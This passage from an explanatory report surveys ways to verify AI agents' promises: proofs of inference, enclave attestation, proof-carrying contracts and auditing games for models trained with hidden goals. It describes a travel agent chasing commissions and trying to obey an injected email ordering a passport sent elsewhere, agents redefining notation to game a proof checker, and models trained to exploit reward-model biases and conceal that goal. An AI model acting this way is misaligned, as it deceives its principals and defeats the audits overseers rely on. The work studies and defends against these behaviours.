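The trade-off is weaker soundness. The guarantee covers only substitute models whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one, and it rests on experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, a small language model. The test caught every substitution in comparisons between models that behaved very differently. The team also tried and failed to forge the intermediate numbers in several ways, but only conjectures that forgery is hard in general. Covering only substantial differences leaves a serious gap for the bookkeeping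 agent. A model retrained to leak files only when a stranger offers money would behave like the original on almost every prompt, so the guarantee would not cover it. The method is also not zero-knowledge.

Other low-overhead methods require more of the verifier. Karvonen and colleagues compare a company's answers with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model, allowing for ordinary numerical noise. With *Maverick*, the company only runs the model, while the customer's computer does the checking and part of the calculation, using up to 7 GB of memory for Llama 4. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol in which two servers compete and at least one is honest. Signed hardware reports also have lower overhead than full proofs.

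### Swapping the model after an audit

The strongest reason to require a proof is model substitution, in which a company has one model audited and uses another. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *zkGPT* that companies may run smaller models to cut costs. Companies may also substitute models to deceive auditors. Anchuri and colleagues give the example of fairwashing, where a company shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one on its customers. The company that built the model may not know about the swap. Anthropic's post describes routing services that secretly pass requests to a different model to save money, and attackers who alter the text on its way to the customer.

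Proofs of inference tie the audit and the later use to the same model fingerprint. During the audit, the company proves that its answers to the test questions came from the model with that fingerprint. Afterwards, it proves the same about its answers to customers. With zero-knowledge proofs, neither the auditor nor the customers need to see the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

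In the owner's case, a pass from her honest verifier raised her confidence in an agent from 80% to 97.4%. If the companies with dishonest agents all learn to show the verifier an honest model instead of their own, it will pass them as often as the others. A pass then leaves her confidence at 80%, and she should refuse every offer. If each answer has to come with a proof against the audited fingerprint, these companies have to submit the model they will use. A pass then raises her confidence to 97.4% again, provided the verifier still catches nine in ten dishonest models.

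To save money, she could ask for proofs of a random 1% of the answers after receiving them. With proofs that cost 50 times as much as inference, this would add about half to the computing bill. A company that used the wrong model for 300 answers would have a 95% chance of being caught. But a company that swapped the model for a single answer would go undetected 99% of the time, and one answer can be enough to leak her customer files.

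### What a perfect proof leaves open

Without an audit, a proof that a model ran is no evidence that an agent will keep its promise, because an agent that would break its promise can be running exactly the model its company named. Even if every company attached flawless proofs to its answers, the owner would be only 80% confident, short of the 90.9% she needs. The soundness error of one in trillions applies only to which model ran, not to what the agent will do in December.

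A company could make a well-behaved, audited model act badly by adding a line to its prompt, such as an instruction to copy the customer list. Sable's verifier requires the complete prompt, including anything the company adds, and rejects a proof that covers hidden text. This protects the owner only if the company is willing to show its instructions and somebody reads them.

The proof also covers only the model's output. If the model writes a command to delete the files, the proof shows that it wrote the command, not that any program carried it out. Contracts that require a proof for each action address that gap. Like replay, a proof can't rule out that a second program copied the files.

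### Whom the customer still has to trust

The customer needs to get the fingerprint from someone other than the company she is checking, because a dishonest company could give her the fingerprint of its cheap model. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint of a model with public weights, but if the model is secret, an auditor or another trusted party has to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the named model.

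She also relies on the program that checks the proof, and Anthropic's team supplied two. One is slow, written in Lean, and formally proven to accept only claims the soundness theorem covers. The other is fast and meant for everyday use but has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security adds that the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system, so a person still has to compare them. The risk is real, since the security firm Trail of Bits reported in April 2026 that flaws in prover code had allowed false proofs.

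Finally, these proofs assume that nobody can construct two sets of weights with the same hash. Anyone who could would be able to have one set audited and use the other.

None of these requirements is easier for an AI agent to meet than for a person. An agent that receives a FlashProve proof has to get the fingerprint from somewhere, run the same verifier and rely on the same hash function as a person, and the check takes about 21 seconds on one processor core for either. When the weights are secret, the agent learns no more about the model behind the answer than its owner does.

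## Signed hardware reports of the code an agent runs

A cryptographic proof can show which model wrote an answer, but not what else ran on the company's server, such as a second program that copied the customer files. Hardware called a trusted execution environment, or enclave, closes much of this gap. It is an isolated part of a processor or server that runs a program in encrypted memory, where even the machine's owner cannot read the program's data or secretly alter its code. Most mobile phones contain a small enclave that protects the data used to recognise their owner's face. Cloud companies rent out larger ones, some of which can hold a language model.

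An enclave can generate its own key pair. If a customer encrypts her files with the public key, only the program inside the enclave can decrypt them, even if other programs on the server copy them. But the enclave would also protect a program that forwards her files to strangers, so she needs to know which program is inside before she sends anything. She can find out from an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code loaded into the enclave.

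### From public code to a signed answer

Many agents run behind a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent reads, writes and does. A company can advertise a guardrail and then not run it, and customers can't check, because the company keeps the agent's prompts and tools secret. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to prove that a public guardrail ran without revealing the agent behind it:

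1. The developer builds the guardrail into a wrapper, a public program that all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls have to pass through, and loads the wrapper into an enclave.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the wrapper as it loads. Engineers call this fingerprint the measurement.
3. The developer loads the private agent, which is not part of the measurement.
4. A user asks a question. The agent answers through the guardrail, and the wrapper hashes the question and answer together.
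5. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and this hash.
6. The user's computer checks the signature against a key that the hardware's maker publishes. It then computes the fingerprint of the public wrapper and the hash of the question and answer, and compares both with the document.

The measurement won't match if the developer changed the guardrail, and the hash won't match if somebody changed the answer on its way to the user. The hardware signs whatever hash the wrapper supplies, so the wrapper's code has to be public for anyone to confirm that it hashes the real exchange.

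The team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's answer in 100. The user's check detected every change. These trials show that the software works as designed, but they did not include attacks on the hardware or attempts to get the guardrail to approve something harmful.

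Jin and colleagues measured an average added delay of 34% in the enclave, with a range of 25% to 38% across four measurements. An answer that took 2.05 seconds on an ordinary server took 2.83 seconds in the enclave. Signing the document took another 0.1 seconds. Checking it took about 5 milliseconds, far less time than checking a cryptographic proof takes.

The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. It cost more mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory. Over a year of continuous use, the difference is about $1,600. If the bookkeeping company passed this on, the owner would keep about 84% of her $10,000 saving, whereas cryptographic proofs could cost her all of it.

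The comparison makes the enclave look better than it should, because no language model ran inside it. The agent sent its requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet, and the guardrail used an outside service to run Llama Guard 3, the model that judged whether messages were safe. The wrapper can confirm that it reached the genuine service, but not which model the service used. A bookkeeping agent built this way would also send customer data out of the enclave every time it called its model. To keep the data inside, the company would have to run the model in an enclave too.

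### A guardrail can run and still fail

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as a proof of safety. In their tests, the attestation was valid whether or not the guardrail judged correctly. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Another, which checks facts by searching the web, missed 19% of false claims and rejected 39% of true ones.

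Suppose the owner had a guardrail that stopped the same share of leaks as Llama Guard 3 caught of unsafe messages. If each of the 200 dishonest agents among her 1,000 offers tries to leak her files once, the guardrail stops 108 of them. Suppose also that she accepts every offer and that a blocked leak leaves her with a good bargain. She then gains $10,000 on each of 908 offers and loses $100,000 on each of the other 92, for a net loss of $120,000, or $120 per offer. She would break even if the guardrail stopped about 55% of leaks, but only if no agent tried more than once.

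A company that tried to get harmful messages past the guardrail would succeed more often than these random misses suggest. The guardrail has to be public, so the company can test messages on its own copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows a valid proof while misleading its users with bad advice.

The private agent is another weak point because it runs inside the enclave. If it can execute commands there, it may be able to switch off the guardrail without changing the measurement. The team recommends that developers be allowed to load only non-executable text later, such as prompts. Their demonstration, a Telegram chatbot, has a smaller gap. Its attestations cover the answer but not the question, so an attested "yes" could have answered any question.

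Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that a credential showing what an AI agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Fixed rules are easier to rely on than a model's judgement. If a wrapper lets the agent send data only to the owner and the tax office, a programmer can read the rule and look for gaps. The attestation then shows that this rule was in force, regardless of the model's output. Attestation can therefore secure the part of the agent's promise that readable code enforces.

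### Tying an audit to a running system

Most companies won't publish all their code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that if the program in the enclave is secret, an attestation shows the customer only that a program with a certain fingerprint is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, describes a way round this. An auditor inspects the secret code once and attaches the result to the code's fingerprint. Customers can later compare that fingerprint with the one in the running system's attestation, without seeing the code.

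In the survey's version, the auditor is a language model in an enclave, so no outsider sees the code. It can look for security holes and backdoors, which are hard to express as the equations a zero-knowledge proof needs. An attestation also shows that the agent a customer is dealing with is running the code in question, which a proof about the code does not. Allen and colleagues leave open how reliably such an auditor can judge code written to deceive it. A developer might, for example, hide instructions to the auditor in the files. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for audits of this kind, fingerprints the files before the audit begins, so the developer at least cannot adapt the hidden instructions to the auditor's questions.

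Auditors read source code, but computers run a compiled version with a different fingerprint. Imamura links the two with certificates from two enclaves. One compiles the source and certifies the fingerprints of both versions. The other runs automated audits on the same source and certifies the verdicts. A customer who combines the certificates learns, without seeing either version, that the running program was compiled from source code that passed the audits.

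A model's weights can't be read like source code, so an auditor has to test how the model behaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the company, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. Both send their material, encrypted, to an enclave that runs the tests and releases a single overall result. The enclave signs this result together with the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions, and the signed result goes into a public log.

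When the company later offers the model to customers, it loads the model into another enclave. This enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the audit record and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the customer can show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

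This protects the owner against a swap after the audit, as a proof of inference does, but every change to the weights requires a new audit. Proof-of-Guardrail avoids these repeat audits because its measurement excludes the agent, so it also guarantees nothing about the agent.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on three standard benchmarks. The graphics processor in the last column ran the uncompressed model.

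| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost per 100,000 tokens** | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| **Tokens per second** | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| **Accuracy on a general-knowledge test** | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The paper's overhead figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to a graphics processor. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, and a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds.

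Most of this overhead arises because Nitro Enclaves lack graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues expected a production system with suitable graphics processors to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference. Allen and colleagues are more optimistic in their survey, citing measurements on Nvidia's enclave-capable graphics processors that show a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. With so little slowdown, a company could attest every answer for far less than it would cost to prove each one cryptographically.

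### Apple's published builds

Millions of people could benefit from attestation without knowing it exists. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request, delete it afterwards, and let nobody see it, including its own staff. The owner wants similar promises from her bookkeeping agent.

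Apple's technical overview *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company enforces the promise. The servers have no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging, so only a few kinds of pre-approved operating data can leave them. Each restart replaces the keys that encrypt the server's storage, which makes anything left there unreadable. These measures are ordinary code and hardware, so the promise doesn't depend on how the language model behaves.

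The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested fingerprints match software in a public log can read it. Apple promises to publish every build it uses within 90 days of logging it. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can download the builds, run them in a simulated server and modify them to look for flaws. Apple has also released the source code of some key components. It pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run code that its attestation doesn't cover.

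An ordinary user does none of this work herself, because her phone makes the comparison automatically and she can rely on researchers' inspections. Apple cannot secretly give her a special version of the software that records her questions, because her phone would reject any version missing from the log, and researchers could find any version in it.

This protection works by deterrence. A bad build could run for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it, and even then somebody would have to notice the problem. Apple also supplies the program on the phone that checks the servers, although it has released that program's source code. The system protects the privacy of questions but does not ensure that the answers are good.

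A bookkeeping agent would be harder to secure in this way, because it has to keep the files for a year rather than a few seconds. Allen and colleagues note that whoever operates an enclave can interrupt it and restart it from an earlier saved state. After the files are deleted in December, the company could restore the saved state from November, which still contains them. Only the attested program could read them, but the promise to delete them would be broken. In the known defences, several machines keep a joint record of the latest state, which can slow the system considerably.

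### Whose word the signature rests on

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the keys that sign it. In the experiments by Jin and by Schnabl and their colleagues, Amazon was the trust anchor for those keys, and it both supplies the enclave and runs the cloud. Allen and colleagues point out that no technical safeguard stops a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. Honest manufacturers also make mistakes. The survey describes a processor flaw that let attackers extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations using software alone.

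People with physical access to the machines have defeated some of these protections, and Intel acknowledges that its server chips are less resistant to physical attack so that they can protect far more memory. Customers therefore also rely on whoever guards the data centre. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might extract data from one of its servers, so it hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests to prevent the attacker from steering a chosen person's data to that server.

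Requiring signatures from several companies reduces dependence on any one of them. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes moving some of the company's workload to Google's data centres, on hardware from Nvidia, Intel and Google. The attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, though Apple alone still approves the software.

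Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the whole audit on different makers' enclaves. This makes a result harder to forge but exposes the weights and test questions in more places. Suppose each of two makers independently had a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that both were compromised, which would let someone forge matching reports, would be only 0.25%. But the chance that at least one leaked the weights or test questions would be 9.75%, up from 5% with a single maker.

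An AI agent has to accept Amazon's or Intel's signing key on trust, just as a person does, and a phone can compare the fingerprints too.

Somebody also has to judge the public code. Jin and colleagues expect that most users won't evaluate guardrails themselves and will rely on a community of researchers who publish benchmarks and try to break the guardrails. When the program is small, users can review it themselves. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes enclaves for services that forward requests to language models, and keeps the trusted program short enough for a single customer, or her coding agent, to review. She then compiles the source herself and checks that the fingerprint matches. This makes it harder for a malicious programmer to hide something in the code, but the paper acknowledges that the audit "rests on review rather than proof".

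## Contracts that demand a proof for every action

A wrapper that lets an agent send data only to the owner and the tax office works whatever the agent's model outputs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which the computer scientists Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi published in October 2026, extends this approach from simple rules to any condition the parties can state precisely. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract, and a program checks the proof. The parties don't have to predict what the agent will do, because it can't act without passing the check.

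Checking actions can also catch problems that don't appear in a model's text. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that found that safety training on text does not carry over to tool calls. A model that refuses in conversation to share a file may still call the tool that sends it.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea goes back to George Necula, who proposed proof-carrying code in 1997. His method lets someone run a stranger's program without having to trust the stranger or analyse the program. The stranger attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient's computer runs the program only if the proof is valid. The essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests the same arrangement for AI agents that share code.

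This division of labour makes sense because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 might try 22 prime numbers before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, the hard part of a formal proof is working out which steps lead to the conclusion.

DupocBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, has to search for the proof itself, which can take exponentially long. In a proof-carrying contract, the agent that wants to act searches for the proof. It can get help from any other AI, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it.

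### The travel contract

In the main example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- The agent may spend at most 2,000 EUR, including fees and bookings not yet charged.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
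- Every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model, named "the expert" in the contract, that judges photos and reviews. Both sides choose this model and its prompt when they sign, and agree to treat its verdicts as true.

The agency's agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a separate deposit of 300 EUR. The agent can affect the outside world only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book one, download mail, send the passport and claim the deposit. The agency gets the deposit when its agent proves that the job is complete. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

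For each tool call, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. In symbols, leaving out delays, the statement is:

For every s with View(s) = v and C(s): there is an s′ with D(s, s′), and every s′ with D(s, s′) satisfies C(s′).

Here s is a possible situation before the call, s′ is a possible situation during or after it, and v is what the agent can see. C(s) means that the clauses hold in s. D(s, s′) means that, according to the tool's description, the call could lead from s to s′. The clauses must keep holding whatever the tool might do, in every situation the agent can't rule out. Without the requirement that at least one s′ exists, a call that the description doesn't cover would pass automatically, because a claim about all outcomes is true when there are none.

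The paper illustrates this with a session in which the agency's agent is not entirely honest. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 EUR because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The agent has to prove that, however the hotel responds, total spending stays within 2,000 EUR, the passport goes to nobody new and every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7. The budget part is true, since 0 + 260 is less than 2,000, but the Belvedere has no rating. The statement is therefore false and has no proof, so the Airlock refuses the call. The agent then asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock recorded the first answer.

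Next the agent tries the Hotel Aurora, which the expert rates 8. To book it for 900 EUR, the agent must prove the same kind of statement. This time every part is true: 0 + 900 is less than 2,000, 8 is at least 7, and the passport stays where it is. The Airlock accepts the proof and books the room, which leaves 1,100 EUR for the other two nights.

The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries to obey but fails, because it can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate. The Airlock doesn't need to detect that the email is an attack, just as it didn't need information about the commission.

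To claim the 300 EUR, the agent has to prove that each of the three nights has a booking and that the consulate has granted the visa. Its first attempt fails because the visa is still pending. The second attempt succeeds after the agent has sent the passport to the consulate and the visa has arrived. The Airlock pays the agency without needing the family's approval, so the family can't withhold the money and the agency can't collect it early.

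A fixed spending rule would be cruder than proofs, which let the agent divide the budget as it chooses. A limit of 600 EUR per night would keep three nights within the budget, but it would forbid the Aurora booking, even though two more nights at 500 EUR each would bring the total to only 1,900 EUR.

Prices and other facts can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must also cover the changes that could happen during a set number of waiting steps. If the agent takes longer than that, the request expires.

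### What the contract guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent wants or tries. If the Airlock pays out the deposit, the goal had been reached when payment began. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

The small-firm owner needed to be 90.9% confident in the bookkeeping agent because a dishonest agent could cost her $100,000. If a clause rules out the act that would cause this loss, even a dishonest agent can't commit it, so she would need less confidence. Repeated attempts would help an agent get past a guardrail that misses some leaks at random, but they don't help here because a false statement has no proof.

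These guarantees hold whatever the agent's character, but only if several other assumptions are true. The checker must accept only valid proofs, and the Airlock must run as specified and be the agent's only way to act. The Airlock's own routine for starting, supervising and ending the contract must respect the clauses. The tool descriptions must include everything that could happen during a call. The Airlock's records must match the world, and the clauses must be enough to protect what the parties care about.

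A payment example shows what it takes for the records to match the world. Suppose the agent pays with virtual cards, each with a spending limit. Before the Airlock requests a card with a limit of 900 EUR, it records 900 EUR as spent. If the payment provider never lets charges exceed a card's limit, then:

actual charges ≤ card limits ≤ recorded spending ≤ 2,000 EUR

If the Airlock waited for receipts instead, the agent could obtain three such cards before the first charge arrived and spend 2,700 EUR. If the provider lets charges exceed the limit by 5%, the Airlock has to record 945 EUR for each card.

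### Who answers for what

The proof checker is the smallest part of the system. To guard against errors in it, the parties can require several independent checkers to accept each proof, so that a false proof gets through only if all of them are wrong. They also have to make sure that the proof is of the right statement. If an agent could redefine the notation so that the statement read "true", its proof would be valid but worthless. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites a case in which AI agents used this trick on a system for submitting Lean proofs. The Airlock prevents this by building the statement from definitions that the agent can't change.

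The Airlock's software is open, and both parties use attestation to confirm which version is running before they sign. Its operator is responsible for keeping the agent away from the passport, the deposit and the payment credentials.

Much of what the tool descriptions claim depends on the outside services. The payment provider has to enforce the card limits, and the hotel has to keep the room. The booking tool's developer has to make it record the hotel's replies correctly. A genuine confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but the hotel might cancel later. The parties therefore have to decide whether "booked" means that the service confirmed a room or that the hotel still holds it. Under the first meaning, the agency could collect 300 EUR even if the hotel has cancelled the room.

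The parties are responsible for the expert and the wording of the clauses. The Airlock can establish that the agreed model gave the Aurora an 8, but not that the Aurora is a good hotel. A hotel could write its description to impress the model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on misleading examples before signing, and specifying in advance what evidence it will see.

For each assumption they can't prove, the parties can name someone responsible, reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or knowingly accept it. The paper recommends that they record these decisions before signing, along with the evidence and what should happen if an assumption fails. For example, a payment provider's promise to cover losses determines who pays if its card limits fail, but it isn't evidence that the limits work.

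### What exists so far

The team wrote its definitions and theorems in Lean, which checked the proofs, and published them with code for the Airlock. Lean can confirm that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but it can't confirm that the assumptions are true, such as that a hotel will keep a room.

The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs. The paper reports no trial with real bookings or payments, and no figures on how often agents find the proofs they need, how long that takes or how much work it takes to write a contract. Ciliberto and colleagues want future tests to count completed tasks and refused calls as well as violations, because a system that refused everything would never break a clause. The published theory covers one agent under one contract, and the team has left subcontracting for a second paper.

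Measurements do exist for a less demanding check. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system in which a gateway approves or denies each step an agent proposes, and a recorder keeps a signed log. A validator can then confirm that every recorded effect had permission, that denied steps had no recorded effects and that nobody altered the log. In a small prototype built at the authors' company, AlphaBitCore, this added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of a batch of tasks. The check shows that an action was authorised, but not that its consequences are acceptable. Finding a proof about consequences could take much longer.

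*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a cryptographic proof to an action instead of a formal proof. The method translates a condition into a formula whose value is zero if the condition is true and positive if it is false. For example, a = b becomes (a − b)². "And" becomes addition, because non-negative numbers add up to zero only if all of them are zero. "Or" becomes multiplication.

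Suppose the consulate is recipient number 5. Let r be the number of the chosen recipient, and let d be 1 if the agent sends the passport and 0 if it doesn't. The condition "the agent doesn't send the passport, or the recipient is the consulate" becomes d² × (r − 5)² = 0. Sending the passport to the consulate gives 1 × 0 = 0, and sending it to recipient 9 gives 1 × 16 = 16. The agent then attaches a short proof that the value is zero, using methods like those for proving which model gave an answer.

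Such a certificate could be zero-knowledge, so an agent could prove that it had stayed within a budget without revealing what it bought. In the Airlock, both parties can read a log of the accepted requests and their proofs. But a certificate covers only a finite table of data that the agent supplies, while the Airlock requires a proof about every outcome a tool might produce. Gabbay has worked out the translation on small examples, such as calculating 2² = 4, and leaves open several questions about a full implementation. He also notes that a certificate doesn't show that the parties chose the right condition.

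### Which promises fit into a contract

Limits on money and data are the easiest promises to state. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) treats budgets as prohibitions and success criteria as obligations, and a contract ends automatically if the agent violates its terms. But stopping an agent after it has overspent doesn't recover the money. The Airlock, by contrast, requires spending to stay within the budget during each call as well as between calls.

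The owner could turn part of her bargain into clauses that let the agent send data only to her and the tax office, and that require the files to be deleted by 31 December. Her case is harder than the family's because a bookkeeping agent has to read the customer files, whereas the Airlock can send a passport without letting the agent see it. As with the attested guardrail, the data would also reach any outside company that runs the language model, so the contract would have to permit this or require an enclave. A clause about recipients also doesn't control what a message contains, so the agent could write a customer's address into the comments on a tax return.

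A contract can cover delivery if some record can show it, such as three booking confirmations and a visa. But the Airlock can only block actions, not make the agent act. An agent that does nothing for 30 days breaks no clause, and the family gets its 300 EUR back but has no trip. Checking individual actions can't enforce effort, although a deadline limits the wait and the deposit gives the agency a reason to work.

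Liability can add to that incentive. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft standard for contracts between agents, proposes that the parties sign a statement of who owes what if a result doesn't arrive, and extends this liability to subcontractors. This liability provides compensation after a failure, which is little help to someone whose passport has been leaked.

Good faith is harder still. Suppose the agency's agent spends 1,900 EUR on three nights in hotels that pay commissions, although equally good rooms were available for 1,200 EUR. Every hotel is rated 7 or higher and the total is within the budget, so the agent hasn't broken any clause, but the family has lost 700 EUR, more than twice the agency's deposit. The Airlock stopped the Belvedere booking because of the hotel's rating and would have allowed it with a rating of 7, even though the hotel paid a commission.

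The family could add a clause that the agent must choose the cheapest suitable room from an agreed search service. That would prevent this abuse, but the agent could still pick an inconvenient location or the least comfortable room. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agent optimising within the clauses will exploit any gap between the clauses and what the parties wanted. The parties could appoint another model as an expert to judge whether the agent had acted in the family's interest, but the family would then be relying on that model's judgement, which the contract would enforce.

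A contract also protects only the interests written into it. The paper warns that enforceable agreements could support harmful coordination or make threats more credible, and suggests that some contracts should require outside approval.

### What a layperson can check

A family could read the three clauses in ordinary language, and would notice if the budget were 20,000 EUR instead of 2,000. They would find it much harder to tell whether the formal version means the same thing, or what both versions leave out. For example, the goal in the example contract doesn't mention a town. It requires only that for every night n there is some hotel h and some amount m such that (h, n, m) is among the bookings, so the agency could collect its 300 EUR for booking three hotels in three different countries.

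Examples may be easier to judge than formulas. Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI systems, called formalizers, that draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for outcomes that would satisfy the contract but disappoint the people signing it. A formalizer might show the family a trip with a flight on one date and a hotel on another. Anyone can see that such a trip is useless, and a program can confirm that the draft allows it. The family would still depend on the formalizer to find the important examples, and nobody has tested how well this works.

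Reviewed templates would let many customers share the cost of expert scrutiny. If a thorough review of a bookkeeping contract cost $20,000, a single owner who saves $10,000 a year wouldn't find it worth paying for, but 10,000 owners could split it for $2 each. Each owner would need to check only what she filled in, such as the permitted recipients and the deletion date, and could compare the template's published fingerprint with the one the reviewers approved. She would be trusting the reviewers to have thought of cases like the three countries.

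AI agents probably have an advantage over people in negotiating such contracts. Although the Airlock checks proofs the same way for everyone, an agent that reads formal language fluently could propose a clause that looks harmless but works in its favour. With a standard template, the owner could at least see which clauses the other side had changed and refuse any she didn't understand.

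## Audits of models with a deliberately hidden goal

A proof-carrying contract can stop an agent from breaking a clause, but not from exploiting gaps in the contract. To find out whether the agent's model is disposed to do that, a customer might hire an expert to question the model, search its training data and examine its weights. Such an audit is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what an ordinary model is disposed to do. Researchers therefore test such audits with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret goal and other people try to find it.

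### Anthropic's auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's secret goal concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The model aimed to give answers that a reward model would overrate, even if they were worse for the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using the same three stages of training:

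1. The model learned from invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as overrating answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. Further training rewarded it for exploiting these biases, except for five that the researchers held back.
3. A last round of training taught it to conceal the goal under questioning.

The rebuilt model also began to exploit the five biases that the researchers had held back. These had appeared only in documents, so the model had apparently learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models rather than a list of separate habits.

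Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who didn't know its hidden goal. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, didn't find it.

Auditors can uncover a hidden goal by having a language model write the user's side of a conversation, since it can continue any text. A model that has learned to conceal the goal in its answers may reveal it when it writes the user's next message. This worked in 1.2% of samples from the original model. Having it continue a text about an unnamed "assistant" with strange habits worked in 11.4%, so 20 samples would give a 91% chance of revealing the goal at least once. Auditors also used sparse autoencoders, which split the numbers inside a model into components that often correspond to recognisable topics.

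The rebuilt model concealed its goal better, and both ways of continuing text almost always failed to reveal it. Before the third stage of training, a tester asked the model why it had stated a probability both as a percentage and as odds, and it explained that reward models favour this. After the third stage, it replied that it found odds helpful. The researchers found a component that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, but they don't know whether an auditor would have understood what the component meant.

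### Auditing by AI agents

AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly because they can start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. Anthropic's 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model from the original game, examine its internals and search its training data. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The tools for examining internals and searching the data were key to finding the goal. Anthropic cautions that it also used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may not be representative.

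Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review the transcripts. One reader of the post objected that the agents had missed some of the most dangerous behaviours, including deliberately poor research.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later built *AuditBench*, a larger collection of test models with 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third only praises Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. The team planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then applied one of two kinds of concealment training, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Without concealment training, the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts.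 The stronger kind of concealment training cut this to about 2%.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each test model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right.

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
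| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a program that tests models in conversation | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

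The improvement came from the helper model, which wrote a wide range of prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the auditor often underused its tools, and it never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool made audits worse because it led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor then followed these false leads.

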